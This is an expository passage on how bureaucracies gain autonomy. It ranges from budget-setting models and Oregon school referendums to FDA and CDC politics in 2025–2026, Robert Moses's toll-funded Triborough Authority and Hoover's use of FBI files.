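Boards acted less strategically after losing a vote. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) had extended the theory to a series of votes, predicting that a board would start with a high request and then reduce it. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget at the first vote. Of the other 42 boards, 16 resubmitted the same figure, 3 raised it slightly, and only 10 cut it by more than 2%. All 42 districts eventually passed a budget, four of them at the fourth vote. Ladha and colleagues suggest that the prospect of closure may have brought out more supporters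 and changed some opponents' minds. They cite a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget, then approved an identical one after more women with school-age children voted.

Data from 1971 alone cannot rule out that districts with low fallbacks differed from the rest in some other way. A better test became possible in May 1987, when Oregon voters approved a constitutional amendment with 55.5% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Limits on School District Property Taxes, Measure 2 (May 1987)*. The amendment let a district that lost its budget vote keep levying what voters had last approved. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal's *The twilight of the setter* compared spending decisions before and after the change, and found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is the most direct evidence for the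 theory, because the amendment changed the very rule that should matter if the theory is right.

The new rule protected the previous year's dollar amount without adjusting for inflation, so the protected funding bought less each year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* reported that critics were calling the rule a "safety noose" and that the state superintendent said it was not enough for many districts. Two years later, 100 of Oregon's 303 districts still had to ask voters for money every year, according to Education Week (1989).

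District size also seems to matter. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, 1987) studied 544 districts in New York State and found that large ones behaved more like budget maximizers, while small ones stayed closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) found that large Oregon districts used low fallbacks to get more than the median voter wanted between 1981 and 1986. But those districts also replaced local taxes with state aid almost dollar for dollar, which is nearly the opposite of what Ladha and colleagues had found for 1971. The effect of the fallback therefore has more consistent support than the idea that voters never notice outside money.

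### How a legislature can bargain

Miller and Moe regarded school referendums as probably the most realistic application of Niskanen's model, because thousands of voters can't negotiate with a superintendent the way a congressional committee can negotiate with a bureau. They doubted that it described legislatures. In the model, the sponsor tells the bureau the most it would pay for every possible output and then lets the bureau choose, but a sensible buyer wouldn't reveal those amounts or leave the choice to the bureau.

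Niskanen answered that legislators who are especially keen on a service tend to control the committee that oversees it. Such a committee wants a large output and can present it to the rest of the legislature as a single yes-or-no choice. Miller and Moe replied that research on budgeting had mostly found appropriations committees to be frugal, and that if keen committees were the problem, the legislature could choose different ones.

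In their own model, the committee pays a fixed price per unit. They consider two ways it might deal with the bureau:

- **The committee hides its demand.** It makes the bureau say first how much it would deliver at each possible price. At any given price, the bureau gets its largest budget by promising as much as that price will cover. It doesn't know what the committee wants, so it has no way to tell which lie would pay, and its best answer reveals its true average cost. In the numerical example, the committee buys the efficient 15 units at 55 each and keeps the entire surplus of 450.
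- **The committee reveals its demand.** The bureau works out which price will bring in the most money and supplies cost information to match. The committee pays 60 each for 20 units. This is too many, but the committee still keeps a surplus of 400.

Niskanen's result of 30 units and no surplus returns only when a keen committee reveals its demand and is limited only by the need for a majority in the full legislature. Miller and Moe concluded that legislatures were more to blame than bureaus for excessive budgets.

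They also thought committees could learn about costs. A committee can decide what figures a bureau must submit and in what form, and it can collect its own data on prices. For instance, in a dispute over which aircraft should support ground troops, Congress had a unit price for each aircraft, such as $4.6 million for the Harrier, and could order as many of each as it liked.

This answer works best for a service that a committee can buy in varying quantities and compare with alternatives. It works less well when everyone knows how badly the sponsor needs the service. For example, a legislature at war can't easily hide how much it wants an army. Miller and Moe acknowledge that a committee's decisions gradually reveal its demand, although elections and changes in membership make past decisions a less reliable guide.

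Politicians can also influence a bureau in ways that neither model includes, such as replacing its head, which had more effect than budgets in Wood and Waterman's study.

### Do officials want larger budgets?

The assumption about motives has attracted the most criticism. In *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat*, Dolan (2002) used data from 1996 and 1997 to compare the public's spending preferences on 15 programmes with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top career officials in the US government. Government Executive (2002) reported that 47% of the public wanted more spending on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10% of the executives. The executives were keener than the public to increase spending only on the environment and foreign aid.

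They did not favour their own departments either. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled. They thought public schools, which the department did not run, deserved an increase more than these areas did.

Dolan offered some reasons for caution about her findings. Senior officials know how much the government already spends, while the public often calls government wasteful and then asks for more of nearly every programme. It is also easier to be frugal in a survey than when one's own budget is at stake. Niskanen's theory requires officials to want more than their sponsor, Congress, but Dolan compared them with the public. Her findings are still hard to reconcile with his claim that nearly everything officials value grows with their budget.

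Some economists suggested instead that officials want slack, meaning money left over after the necessary costs. According to Miller and Moe, Niskanen gave officials more complicated motives in a revised model in 1975. Changing the assumed motive affects the predicted output more than it affects who has the bargaining power. In the numerical example, a bureau that wanted only slack, and could still make an all-or-nothing offer, would produce the efficient 15 units. But it would charge 1,275 for work that cost 825, and the sponsor would again gain nothing. A finding that officials do not seek the largest budget therefore does not by itself show that politicians control them.

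Romer and Rosenthal's argument does not require officials to be selfish. They point out that a superintendent may sincerely believe that education matters more than voters realize. Such a superintendent will want a larger budget than the median voter does, and will benefit from a bad fallback just as a self-interested one would.

### Competing bureaus

Niskanen's remedy was to let bureaus compete. If a sponsor can buy a similar service elsewhere, it won't pay much more than the alternative costs, so a bureau with a rival should be relatively efficient. He complained that governments instead made it difficult to create new bureaus or to let existing ones offer new services, and that reformers liked to merge bureaus that did similar work. Such mergers remove an alternative supplier along with the duplication.

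Miller and Moe agreed with Niskanen that competition between bureaus helps, but they criticized his reasoning. They saw no solid basis for his assumption that splitting work between several bureaus would lower its cost. They argued that competition helps because the committee learns what the work costs from rival bids, and because no single bureau can then exploit what it knows about the committee's demand. In the numerical example, enough competition would move output from 20 units to the efficient 15, even if the committee kept revealing its demand. They were less enthusiastic about handing the work to private firms. With the same numbers, a single private contractor would supply only 10 units, because it would restrict output to raise its profit.

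A rival bureau gives the sponsor a better fallback. In 1905, Congress could move the national forests from the Interior Department to the Department of Agriculture because Agriculture already had a bureau of foresters. But a rival has to be able to do the work when the sponsor needs it. If a replacement would take ten years to build, the existing bureau can charge almost as if it had no competitor until then. Two bureaus could also agree to support each other's budgets, leaving the sponsor paying for duplication with little competition.

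### What happens when the sponsor refuses

In all these models, a bureau has only the money that its sponsor approves or that the law provides as a fallback. If the sponsor says no, the bureau gets only the fallback, which may be nothing, so refusal hurts the officials as well as the people they serve. This would not be true of a body with its own revenue.

The models also assume that officials obey the vote. Oregon school boards threatened to close schools if voters refused a tax, and some schools did close when voters refused it. The boards then held another vote rather than collect the tax anyway.

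A board also could not change the fallback, because the constitution had fixed it, and voters could find out what it was with some effort. In *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, Banks (1990) considered the case where only the proposer knows what will follow a refusal. The proposal then gives voters some information about how bad the fallback is, and a clever official will take this into account when deciding what to ask for.

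An official who could make the fallback worse would be in an even stronger position. In the last row of the table, the prospect of losing a further 800 raised the bureau's budget from 2,100 to 3,200. If the bureau could cause that loss itself, it could ask for a larger budget by threatening a larger loss. Cutting off its money would protect the sponsor only if the staff also obeyed an order to stop.

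## The FDA and the CDC since 2025: how far reputation protects an agency

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which grew out of Harvey Wiley's food and drug law, became Carpenter's main example of an agency that drew power from its reputation. Since January 2025, the second Trump administration has dismissed thousands of FDA employees and pushed out a commissioner. It has done much the same to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks diseases and recommends vaccines. Both agencies belong to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long criticized vaccines.

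### A veto over new drugs

Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2007; published in full in 2010), a history of drug regulation, begins with the FDA's unusual legal power to keep a prescription drug off the American market until it has declared the drug safe and effective. Most regulators can act against a product only once it is on sale, for instance by fining the maker or seizing stock. A company that applies for approval has usually spent years on the drug, so it has a strong reason to run its trials the way the FDA wants. Foreign companies also run their trials this way, because they make more money in the United States than anywhere else.

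Congress granted this power in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 a poisonous medicine, elixir of sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress gave the FDA authority to check that drugs were safe before companies sold them. In 1962 it added authority to judge whether drugs worked and to regulate clinical research. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a former FDA employee's review of Carpenter's book, retells his account of how the second law passed. FDA officials had helped to draft a bill, which then stalled. Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee leaked a story to the Washington Post about Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer who had refused to approve thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects abroad. The Post ran the story in July, President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill by October. Carpenter concludes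 that both laws also depended on the FDA and its allies in Congress, who were already campaigning for them and shaped how the public understood each crisis.

The FDA could give orders and refuse approval, but Carpenter thinks its "conceptual power", the ability to define the terms in which everyone else works, mattered most. FDA officials set out the phases of a clinical trial, decided what would count as evidence that a drug works, and made randomized trials standard practice.

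The FDA's veto over new drugs and its reputation strengthened each other. Companies feared a refusal. Carpenter told Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that the public believed the agency had kept people safe and generally "gets it right". Politicians of all kinds used its image as a protector to promote their own proposals. But officials who depend on their agency's reputation also have to protect it. In the 1980s patients with cancer and AIDS accused the FDA of withholding drugs from dying people. Carpenter found that this attack on its morality changed its behaviour far more than years of complaints that new drugs reached Europe first.

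*Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, admired the book as history but found it less useful for understanding why regulators act as they do. One difficulty is that the FDA's veto and its reputation developed together, so its history up to 2010 can't show how much influence either would have had without the other. Events since 2025 come closer to separating them, because the veto has stayed in place while politicians have changed who uses it.

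### FEMA's rise and fall

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gained and lost a good reputation much faster. In *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003*, Roberts (2004) argues that FEMA went from near-abolition to being one of the most popular agencies in government because it became known for anticipating what politicians and the public needed and supplying it efficiently. Members of Congress had talked of closing it after its slow response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992. James Lee Witt, whom President Clinton put in charge the next year, shifted its focus from surviving a nuclear war to dealing with floods, storms and earthquakes.

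This popularity did not keep FEMA independent for long. In 2003, after the September 11 attacks, it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, whose main concern was terrorism. In *Private Choices, Public Harms*, Roberts lists the tension between security and other missions among the things that have since made disaster preparation harder. FEMA's poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 then badly damaged its reputation.

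*The Political Economy of FEMA* examined disaster aid between the merger and Katrina. States that mattered politically to the president still received more disaster declarations, but states with members on FEMA's oversight committees no longer received more money. The merger seems to have reduced those committees' influence but not the president's. The finding also raises doubts about how independent FEMA had been at its height, since some of its admirers in Congress may have liked it for what it spent in their states.

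### Trust before 2025

The FDA's reputation was falling long before Kennedy arrived. From 1992 it charged companies fees for reviewing their drugs, which led critics to suspect that it was beholden to the companies. In 2004 the public learned that it had been slow to act on evidence that Vioxx, a popular painkiller, caused heart attacks and strokes. According to Asterisk, the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006.

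The pandemic made matters worse. FDA reviewers worked around the clock and authorized COVID-19 vaccines in record time, but the agency then suffered one of the sharpest losses of reputation in its history as opinion about the vaccines divided along party lines. This is hard to reconcile with a theory that links reputation to performance.

Trust in the CDC also split by party. Polls by KFF, a health research organization, found that Republicans' trust in the CDC for coronavirus information fell by about 30 percentage points between April and September 2020, a much larger drop than among Democrats. After Kennedy became health secretary, Democrats' trust fell too, and by early 2026 fewer than half of adults trusted the CDC for vaccine information.

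### Dismissals and departures

Kennedy dismissed 3,500 FDA employees, roughly 20% of the workforce, according to Truthout's *Trump's FDA Chief Is Pushed Out*. Asterisk puts the share of jobs lost to staff cuts lower, at 15%. Scott Gottlieb, FDA commissioner in Trump's first term, reports in *Making the FDA Great Again* that the agency's cancer centre had about 100 clinical reviewers in January 2025 and has since lost about half of them. He adds that the agency has struggled with basic functions such as organizing inspections.

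In March 2025, HHS announced that it would cut about 2,400 jobs at the CDC. In August, the White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office, and several senior CDC officials resigned in protest. Monarez told senators that Kennedy had demanded that she approve in advance whatever his new vaccine advisers recommended, which he denied. In October, HHS sent dismissal notices to about 1,300 more CDC employees, then almost immediately withdrew about half of them, saying it had sent them by mistake.

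Trump chose Marty Makary as FDA commissioner, but Makary resigned on May 12, 2026. People familiar with his departure told CBS News (*Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*) that White House pressure over flavoured vapes had caused serious friction. Anti-abortion groups also wanted him to act faster against the abortion drug mifepristone. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer and friend of Donald Trump Jr., became acting commissioner.

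Trump then nominated Heidi Overton, one of his White House advisers, but withdrew her name in November because Republican senators were wavering (AP, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). Diamantas resigned effective December 4, and Kennedy's ally Sara Brenner replaced him as acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so Trump may not be able to get a permanent commissioner confirmed.

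Politicians also became involved in decisions about particular products. In April 2025 Brenner, then a senior FDA official, told vaccine staff to delay a decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA approved it a month later, with restrictions and follow-up requirements it had not imposed before. Tradeoffs' *As Drama at Trump's FDA Subsides, Doubts and Damage Linger* (2026) interviews a reporter who found that the agency was consulting the White House about which drugs should get a faster review.

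Companies still can't sell a drug without the FDA's approval, so its legal veto is as strong as before. But they now have a reason to please the White House as well as the FDA's scientists. Control of the Interstate Commerce Commission's licensing power shifted in a similar way when Reagan appointed a new chairman.

### The vaccine panel

The administration met more resistance over vaccines. The CDC's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices is a panel of outside experts whose votes decide which vaccines most private health plans must cover without charge. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members, citing financial ties to drug companies, and chose replacements. This account comes from tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, published by Children's Health Defense, an activist group that Kennedy used to lead. In January 2026 the government cut the number of vaccines it routinely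 recommended for children by about a third.

The American Academy of Pediatrics, the American Public Health Association and other medical and public health groups sued. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointments, the new panel's votes and the revised childhood schedule. He ruled that the panel needed balanced views and proper expertise, and that the CDC should have consulted it before changing the schedule.

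The government appealed only the ruling on appointments. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, Siri, a lawyer who supports Kennedy's changes, complained that the Justice Department had filed no evidence of the new members' credentials and had not asked to suspend the order during the appeal. He suspected that it wasn't really trying to win. At a hearing on October 6, a government lawyer gave a different explanation for the delay. He argued that the panel could not meet because a judge might block any new appointments too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The government may still win this part of the case. One appeals judge said he could not tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

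The panel has not met since December 2025. In August 2026 the FDA approved a new Moderna flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over, but private insurers don't have to pay for it without a vote from the panel. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* describes a 63-year-old man with asthma who had to pay $40 for his.

Other organizations have filled part of the gap. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that health insurers have promised that through 2027 they will keep covering the vaccines the panel had already recommended, and that physician groups have written their own guidance. An expert quoted in IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) advises checking what the CDC publishes against other sources. These substitutes protect patients, but they also make restoring the CDC's authority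 less urgent.

Trump has also run into practical limits. In August 2026 he signed an order calling for separate vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella in place of the combined one. No company has approval to sell the separate vaccines in the United States, so the order alone does not make them available.

### The law on dismissal

The president could always dismiss the FDA commissioner and the CDC director at will. Members of many regulatory commissions had more protection until June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner whom Trump had removed despite a law that allowed dismissal only for cause, such as neglect of duty.

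The court ruled six to three that this law was unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that the FTC uses this power when it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. Its members must therefore answer to him, and he must be able to remove them. The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed laws like this one.

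The ruling probably lets a president dismiss the members of dozens of other commissions at will. The court did not decide how far the ruling applies below the top of an agency, and the dissenting judges asked what it would mean for ordinary civil servants.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. By five votes to four, the court upheld the law protecting governors and let Cook stay while her case continues. It held that Trump should have given her notice and a chance to answer the allegations. It did not rule on whether they would justify dismissal if true, and Trump could try again, according to Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*.

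The majority justified the exception on historical grounds, comparing the Federal Reserve to the national banks of the early republic, which politicians did not run either. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only monetary policy deserved this treatment, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in that case, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority also worried that leaving the question open would cast doubt on one of the world's most important financial institutions. If that worry influenced the result, some of the Federal Reserve's protection comes from material leverage, because the justices feared what might happen to the economy if the protection were removed.

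Congress can still influence commissions in other ways. For example, it could require a commission to have a minimum number of members before acting, which would let the Senate stop the commission's work by refusing to confirm anyone. Congress could also take back powers it has delegated, but Justice Neil Gorsuch expects that a president would veto such a law.

### The case for democratic control

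Supporters of these changes argue that they make government more democratic. Chief Justice John Roberts gave the constitutional version of this argument in *Slaughter*, writing that officials who use the president's power must answer to him so that he can answer to the people (quoted in Texas Standard). If officials could ignore him, voters could elect a new president and still get the same policies.

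This argument is strongest where a decision depends on values as well as evidence. Scientists can estimate how many smokers will switch to flavoured vapes and how many teenagers will start using them, but they have no special authority to decide how to weigh one against the other. Siri argues that the old vaccine panel promoted vaccines with little regard for safety and that Kennedy's appointments made it more balanced. In The New York Times' *F.D.A. Turmoil Keeps Spotlight on Its Commissioner*, a White House spokesman cited the FDA's announcements about artificial food ingredients and red tape as proof that its leaders were delivering for the public.

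But voters also elect Congress, and Murphy's ruling rested on legal requirements for the vaccine panel. A president who ignores such requirements overrides elected legislators as well as unelected scientists. BioSpace's *White House yanks Overton nomination hours before committee vote* reports a related complaint from Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the Senate health committee. Cassidy said that Kennedy gave him guarantees before being confirmed, then broke them and explained that the president had told him to do something else. The administration has therefore strengthened the president's control over these agencies, partly by weakening Congress's.

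### Did reputation fail?

The treatment of the FDA and the CDC since 2025 is a weak test of what a strong reputation can do. In Carpenter's theory, reputation protects only agencies with admirers in several parties and social groups, and by 2025 neither agency clearly had that kind of support. Reputation appears not to have protected either one, since no coalition stopped the staff cuts or saved Makary and Monarez. Drug companies were worried about the FDA, according to Asterisk, but they needed its approval for their products, which gave them a reason not to quarrel with the people in charge.

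A second interpretation is that the agencies' reputations had already split by party. This better explains why Trump could act against them without losing much support, since many of the people who objected would not have voted for him anyway. It explains less about Makary, whose troubles came from the White House and its allies. The polls also measured trust in the agencies, not whether people would punish a politician for interfering with them.

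On the third reading, reputation still gave some protection, by making interference politically riskier and forcing partial retreats. The FDA approved the Novavax vaccine, and Diamantas brought back meetings of its outside advisers. Overton's defeat is weaker evidence. Gardner's *Cassidy sets deadline for FDA chief vote* reports that Josh Hawley, one of the Republicans with doubts, was concerned about the FDA's review of mifepristone. Anti-abortion senators pressing the FDA over a particular drug were hardly defending its independence. Trump then installed Brenner, who is closer to Kennedy and did not need the Senate's consent to serve in an acting role.

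A judge ordered the largest reversal, which concerned childhood vaccines. The CDC's standing among doctors may have helped indirectly, because medical associations brought the lawsuit and wrote their own guidance while the panel was frozen. But they won because Kennedy had not met the law's conditions, and they could have won the same case on behalf of an agency with a poor reputation.

The second reading therefore explains most of what happened, and the third is partly convincing for vaccines. In both agencies the legal powers belonged to the office rather than to whoever held it, so the administration could redirect those powers by replacing the agencies' leaders. The FDA's cancer reviewers were much harder to replace, but this did not protect their jobs, because politicians felt the loss only after the reviewers had left and could no longer bargain.

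## The Triborough Authority and Hoover's FBI: independence through money and files

Presidents changed the course of the ICC and the FDA by putting new people in charge. This doesn't work if politicians can't replace an agency's head, or don't dare to. Robert Moses was chairman of the Triborough Bridge Authority in New York from 1936 to 1968, under five mayors. J. Edgar Hoover headed the FBI from 1924 to 1972, under eight presidents.

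Newspapers praised both men for most of their careers, so admiration explains some of their independence. But Moses also had toll money that no legislature could cut off, and Hoover had files on the politicians above him.

### How tolls paid for bonds

A public authority is a corporation that a state creates to build and run something, often a bridge or a road, and that charges people to use it. It has to pay for construction before it can collect tolls, so it borrows by selling bonds and repays the bondholders from the tolls. If the tolls fall short, neither the state nor the city has to make up the difference.

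New York created the Triborough Bridge Authority in 1933 to finish a bridge linking Manhattan, the Bronx and Queens, and let it sell up to $35 million in bonds. The next year Mayor Fiorello La Guardia removed one of its commissioners for corruption and gave Robert Moses the seat. According to *The Power Broker III* (1974), an article by Moses's biographer Robert Caro, La Guardia did not think such appointments mattered much. People expected an authority to build one thing, pay off its bonds and shut down.

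Moses saw that an authority could survive by continually starting projects that needed new bonds. Friedman quotes Caro's explanation that an authority which only collected tolls would eventually pay off its bonds and have to close. The tolls from existing bridges also helped the authority borrow for the next project.

A hypothetical authority with $10 million a year in toll revenue left after running costs could repay about $198 million borrowed at 4% over 40 years. Lenders would want a safety margin and so would lend less, but the authority could still start on a major bridge at once, without asking anyone to raise a tax.

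Triborough opened the Bronx–Whitestone Bridge in 1939, the Brooklyn–Battery Tunnel in 1950, the Throgs Neck Bridge in 1961 and the Verrazzano–Narrows Bridge in 1964. Between 1940 and 1946 it also absorbed the authorities that ran the city's other toll crossings. It had enough money to build more than crossings, and put $26.5 million of toll revenue into the New York Coliseum, a $35 million convention centre. In 2023 the authority collected more than $2.4 billion in tolls from 335 million vehicles, or about $7 per vehicle.

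Legislators who disliked Moses's plans had no annual appropriation to cut, because Triborough collected its own tolls. An Oregon school board, by contrast, had to ask voters again when they refused it money.

### Powers that the state had promised not to touch

According to Caro's biography, Moses protected Triborough's powers, which the legislature could normally have taken away by passing a law, by writing them into the authority's agreements with bondholders. The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, and a bond is a contract, so a legislature that removed those powers risked violating the Constitution.

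The state itself pledges, in *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 563*, not to "limit or alter" the authority's right to run its crossings and set the tolls it needs until the authority has repaid its bonds in full. It also promises to allow no competing road crossings. As the law now stands, this rules out new ones over the East River north of 73rd Street in Manhattan and south of the Queensboro Bridge, leaving a gap of about a dozen blocks between the two areas. Niskanen complained that governments made it hard to create rival bureaus, and here the government had signed a contract not to create one.

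Under *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 552-A*, when Triborough merged with other authorities, the combined body took on those authorities' pledges to their bondholders. A legislature that wanted to undo the arrangement therefore had to deal with several sets of lenders.

These contracts did not protect everything Moses wanted to do. Triborough was safest running what it had already built, but a new project often needed somebody's permission. Moses planned a bridge from Brooklyn to the southern tip of Manhattan, but the War Department refused to allow it because it might block ships from reaching the Brooklyn Navy Yard. In 1940 the legislature withdrew Triborough's right to build it.

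Outsiders also had trouble finding out what the authority was doing. The New York Post asked to inspect its files, and an appeals court ruled unanimously that it could, but the state's highest court overturned that ruling. Burke, writing for the majority in *New York Post Corp. v. Moses* (1961), held that public authorities are "independent and autonomous" and that their files are not public records. Fuld dissented, arguing that the state's public records law covered the authority too.

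Burke pointed out that many officials could still investigate Triborough, including the mayor, the state and city comptrollers and the chairmen of two legislative committees. But if they found something wrong, they could not cut the authority's budget.

### How Moses lost his jobs

Before Triborough collected any tolls, public admiration protected Moses. In 1934 Franklin Roosevelt's administration threatened to withhold federal money from the bridge unless he left the board. The newspapers took his side, and in 1935 the administration gave in.

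Moses went on to hold many city and state posts at once, and when a politician crossed him he would threaten to resign from them. *The Power Broker #12*, an episode of 99% Invisible's podcast series on Caro's book, describes how the threat stopped working. Moses lost a public fight with a group of mothers over a restaurant car park in Central Park, and newspapers began to report corruption in his housing projects. He then gave up his city jobs to run the 1964 World's Fair. In 1962 he tried his usual threat on Governor Nelson Rockefeller, who accepted his resignation from the state posts, though Moses kept Triborough.

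This is close to a real-world version of the test in which public esteem for a body collapses. Moses lost the posts that depended on his reputation but kept the one backed by tolls and bond contracts for another six years. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Triborough chairmanship also had a fixed term, and the mayor rather than the governor filled it.

The fair turned out badly. Moses spent as freely as he had at Triborough, and the fair corporation spent twice its original budget in its first year. Caro pointed out that nobody has to go to a fair the way people have to use a bridge to get where they are going.

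In 1966 Mayor John Lindsay proposed merging Triborough with the agency that ran the city's subways and buses. Moses called the idea absurd, and the legislature rejected Lindsay's bill. Rockefeller then proposed a larger merger under a state agency, which would use Triborough's surplus tolls to help keep subway fares low. According to *The Billionaire's Ambitions*, Rockefeller and his aide William Ronan presented the plan to the legislature in early 1967. *Rockfeller proposes what would become MTA*, a set of notes on newspaper coverage, records that Rockefeller designed the plan to avoid legal questions about the bondholders' rights.

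Moses had always objected to spending tolls on other agencies, but in March 1967 he accepted the merger. He also campaigned for the $2.5 billion transit bond issue that went with it, apparently because he expected an important role in the new agency. He didn't get one, and Caro writes that by 1968 Moses realized he had either misunderstood Rockefeller or been cheated by him.

The bondholders might still have stopped the merger in court. Their trustee, which acted for all of them, was Chase Manhattan Bank, whose president was the governor's brother David. The bank settled in February 1968, and on March 1 Triborough became part of the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA). Moses stayed on only as a consultant.

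Under Rockefeller, the state changed who sat on the authority's board without having to break the bond contracts, and the lenders kept their claim on the tolls. New York State's *Triborough bridge and tunnel authority*, the section of the law that sets up the board, now gives every seat to the MTA's chairman and members. Since the merger, the authority has passed more than $10 billion to public transport. The contracts protected the lenders' money, and they had protected Moses only because nobody had offered the lenders an acceptable arrangement without him.

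This might have been harder for a governor without a brother at the bank. In 1977 the Supreme Court struck down, by four votes to three, New Jersey's repeal of a promise to bondholders of the Port Authority, another toll-funded body in the New York area. The promise had limited how much of the Port Authority's money could go to railways. The court said a state may break such a promise only if doing so is reasonable and necessary for an important public purpose.

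### What the FBI knew about politicians

Triborough had largely escaped two of the political checks, budgets and legislation, but the FBI was subject to both. It was part of the Justice Department, it needed money from Congress every year, and the president could dismiss its director at will. Yet no president dismissed Hoover, who was still director when he died in May 1972, aged 77.

Three years later a Senate committee under Frank Church began to investigate the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information*, part of its 1976 report, describes how FBI headquarters asked field offices after each election to summarize whatever they had on new governors and members of Congress, public or not. The division that kept these summaries used them for "congressional liaison", which its head said included "selling" hostile members on liking the FBI.

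The agents who ran field offices also sent Hoover gossip. In 1964 one passed on a story that a senator's allies had offered a congressman $50,000 not to run against him.

Much of the material was less exciting. In 1967 the White House asked about seven senators who had criticized the bombing of North Vietnam, and the FBI reported, among other things, that George McGovern had spoken at a rally organized by a peace group. But even a weak file could do harm, because the FBI passed on old allegations without checking whether they were true.

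Wiretaps and hidden microphones produced more valuable information. In 1961 and 1962 the FBI investigated foreign lobbying over sugar imports, and its agents bugged a hotel room where the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee was meeting foreign officials. They also heard lobbyists discuss which members of Congress they could win over. The FBI later judged that its wiretaps had "contributed heavily" to the administration's success in passing the sugar law it wanted.

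Presidents of both parties received political information from the FBI. Sometimes they or their aides asked for it, and sometimes Hoover sent it without a request:

| President | Example |
|---|---|
| Roosevelt | In 1940 he asked the FBI to file the names of people who sent the White House critical telegrams. |
| Truman | Hoover volunteered a report on a former Roosevelt aide who was trying to influence appointments. |
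| Eisenhower | Hoover sent reports on the lobbying plans of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. |
| Kennedy | Attorney General Robert Kennedy requested wiretaps on a congressional aide, three officials and two lobbyists. |
| Johnson | An aide requested checks on everyone who worked in the Senate office of Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in 1964. |
| Nixon | Wiretaps on 3 journalists and 14 officials, meant to find leaks, also picked up what senators were planning. |

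TIME found no evidence that Truman was interested in the political memos Hoover sent. But the Church Committee concluded that the practice strengthened the FBI's position whichever party was in power.

The FBI also used its files against critics. In 1960 a human relations council in Knoxville, Tennessee, accused it of racial discrimination. The FBI looked up the council's board members and sent the attorney general derogatory claims about them, some more than 20 years old. It also kept a list of hostile people whom its staff were not to contact. The list grew to 332 names, including Rex Stout, a mystery writer who had published an unflattering novel about the FBI.

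Some of the FBI's activities served no president's purposes. In the 1960s it ran secret programmes to disrupt groups it considered dangerous, and its targets eventually included two students who had defended the use of a four-letter word. Agents also wrote to a Texas state senator, posing as an angry parent, in the hope of making the state university act against administrators the agents thought too permissive. An agency that does such things has aims of its own, which is one of Caughey and colleagues' requirements for autonomy.

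### Did presidents fear Hoover or want him?

One explanation for Hoover's long career is that politicians were afraid of his files. Hale Boggs, the House Democratic leader, told colleagues in 1971 that fear of the FBI had kept Congress silent, and that fear of surveillance could restrict people as effectively as surveillance itself. The Church Committee agreed that this fear was widespread and that the belief behind it was accurate. Andrew Young, who entered Congress in 1973, told the committee that new members learned at their orientation that seven agencies kept files on their private lives. Still, the fear did not silence everyone, since Boggs made his accusation on the House floor.

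Beverly Gage's biography *G-Man* (2022) puts much more weight on Hoover's popularity and his usefulness to presidents. Polling supports this emphasis. Gallup found that 84% of Americans had a highly favourable opinion of the FBI in 1965 and 71% did in 1970. A president who dismissed its director would have upset many voters in both parties, as Carpenter's theory of reputation predicts.

Lyndon Johnson's behaviour also supports her. Federal rules required Hoover to retire when he turned 70 on January 1, 1965, so Johnson could have got rid of him by doing nothing. Instead, he signed an order in 1964 exempting Hoover. A president afraid of Hoover might have done the same, but Johnson's staff kept asking the FBI for political information, which suggests that he valued what he was getting.

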